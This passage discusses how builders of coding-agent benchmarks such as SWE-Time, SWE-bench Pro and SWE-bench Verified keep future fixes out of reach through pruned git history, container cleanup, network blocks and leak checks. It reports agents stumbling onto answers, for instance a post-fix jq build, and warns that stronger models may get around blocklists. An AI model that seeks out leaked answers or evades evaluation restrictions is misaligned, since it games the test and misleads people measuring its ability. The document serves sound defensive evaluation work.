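
Deleting branches and tags isn't always enough, because they are only pointers, and a commit can stay in the repository's database for some time after nothing points to it. A benchmark builder should confirm that a known later commit can't be read. Some projects need their history to run their tests, so Cursor restored the original database for scoring after the agent had finished.

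Rolling back the project's folder doesn't affect programs installed elsewhere in the container, so they are easy to overlook. One SWE-bench Multilingual task concerns a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. Jain describes a run in which the container had a copy of jq built after the fix. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug, concluded that someone had already fixed it, and began looking for the fix. *Maco-RL* describes removing build products, installed copies of the target project and parallel source folders, along with the later history, after finding that code copies could give away the whole answer.

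Partial restrictions on web access are difficult to get right. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a setup that blocks five GitHub addresses, and warns that stronger models may find ways around its protections. A blocklist covers only the addresses its builder thought of. Cursor blocks everything except package registries, which is safer, but a registry may offer later releases of the project under test. The builder would need to exclude those, for example with the date limit that SWE-bench-Live's builders put on their installer.

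Some researchers leave the history in place but forbid agents to read it. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes disabling commands that inspect history. If an agent program doesn't allow this, the researchers search the record of each run and count a success as a failure if the agent used one of these commands. This approach is simple, but it also penalises an agent that read only commits from before the cutoff.

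### Past and future in SWE-Time

*SWE-Time*, published in November 2026, separates past from future more carefully. One of its two tasks gives the agent history up to a cutoff, and the other gives it no history.

In the task called Backward, the agent receives a report that something has stopped working and must name the commit that broke it. The agent needs the earlier history because it contains that commit. The number of commits to search ranges from 26 in a case about a failed connection in the download tool curl to 43,902 in a case from the app framework Flutter.

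The benchmark's builders have to hide the later fix and any statement of which commit caused the bug. They cut the history at a point based on when the bug report became available, and delete the commit's identifier and similar clues from the report. They leave the rest of the report, including the symptoms, in the reporter's own words. They also check release notes and other documents in the repository, which may name the faulty commit.

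In the other task, Forward, the agent reads a request for a change and predicts which automated workflows on GitHub the change would trigger. The agent's copy of the project has no Git database, so it can't find later commits there.

A script checks every Backward package before use. It confirms that the cutoff commit is present, that the answer is in the permitted history, and that the next commit on the main line after the cutoff is inaccessible. It also compares the visible files with a recorded fingerprint and looks for leftover references. The builders prepare packages from the same repository one at a time so that history meant for one case doesn't enter another.

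During a run, network restrictions block GitHub and other outside sources but allow the connections the evaluation needs. The grading files arrive only after the agent has finished.

The final human review of Backward removed 26 of 657 cases. Some reports can't be made usable by editing. In one rejected candidate from the Python project, the report contained little beyond the details that identified the faulty commit. Those details made the answer obvious, but removing them would have left the agent with no clear problem to investigate.

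These precautions limit only what the agent can reach during the run. The repositories are public, and *SWE-Time* acknowledges that models may have seen them in training. The same problem led OpenAI to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

### The cost of removing everything

Programmers consult old commits to find out why a line exists, when a behavior changed, or how someone fixed a similar bug. A fresh repository with one commit omits these old commits as well as the future ones.

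In *SWE-Time*, the researchers removed all earlier versions of the code from 300 Backward cases and left only the list of commits with their dates, authors and messages. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 62.0% to 28.0%. Backward is a task about history, so this is probably close to the largest drop that removing past code can cause. An agent fixing an ordinary bug may often need only the current files.

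It is still unknown how much removing the earlier commits hurts models on ordinary bugs. Gupta and colleagues compared the full history with history up to the cutoff, while Cursor compared full history and open web access with neither history nor web access. Running the SWE-Bench Pro tasks with no history and the internet still off would show how much the earlier commits contribute, and how much of the score drops Cursor measured came from losing legitimate help.

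Until someone does this, keeping the history up to the cutoff is the better default, since it removes the answer but keeps what the programmer had. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, describes a similar compromise. The container has no network access and keeps only the history from before the original issue. Replacing the history with a single fresh commit is easier to get right, so it makes sense for builders who can't check each repository.

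The web has no equivalent of a parent snapshot. *BeyondSWE* (2026) points out that commercial coding agents increasingly search the web, while most benchmarks assume that the repository contains the main information an agent needs. Blocking web access can remove part of the task, because some issues link to other pages or images that the agent then can't open. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* acknowledges this but considers the risk of leaks more serious.

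Builders could recover some of this by saving the linked pages as they stood before the fix and adding documentation for the exact package versions in the container. They would also have to check those pages for the answer. If the code has never been public, an agent can use the web freely because the fix isn't online.
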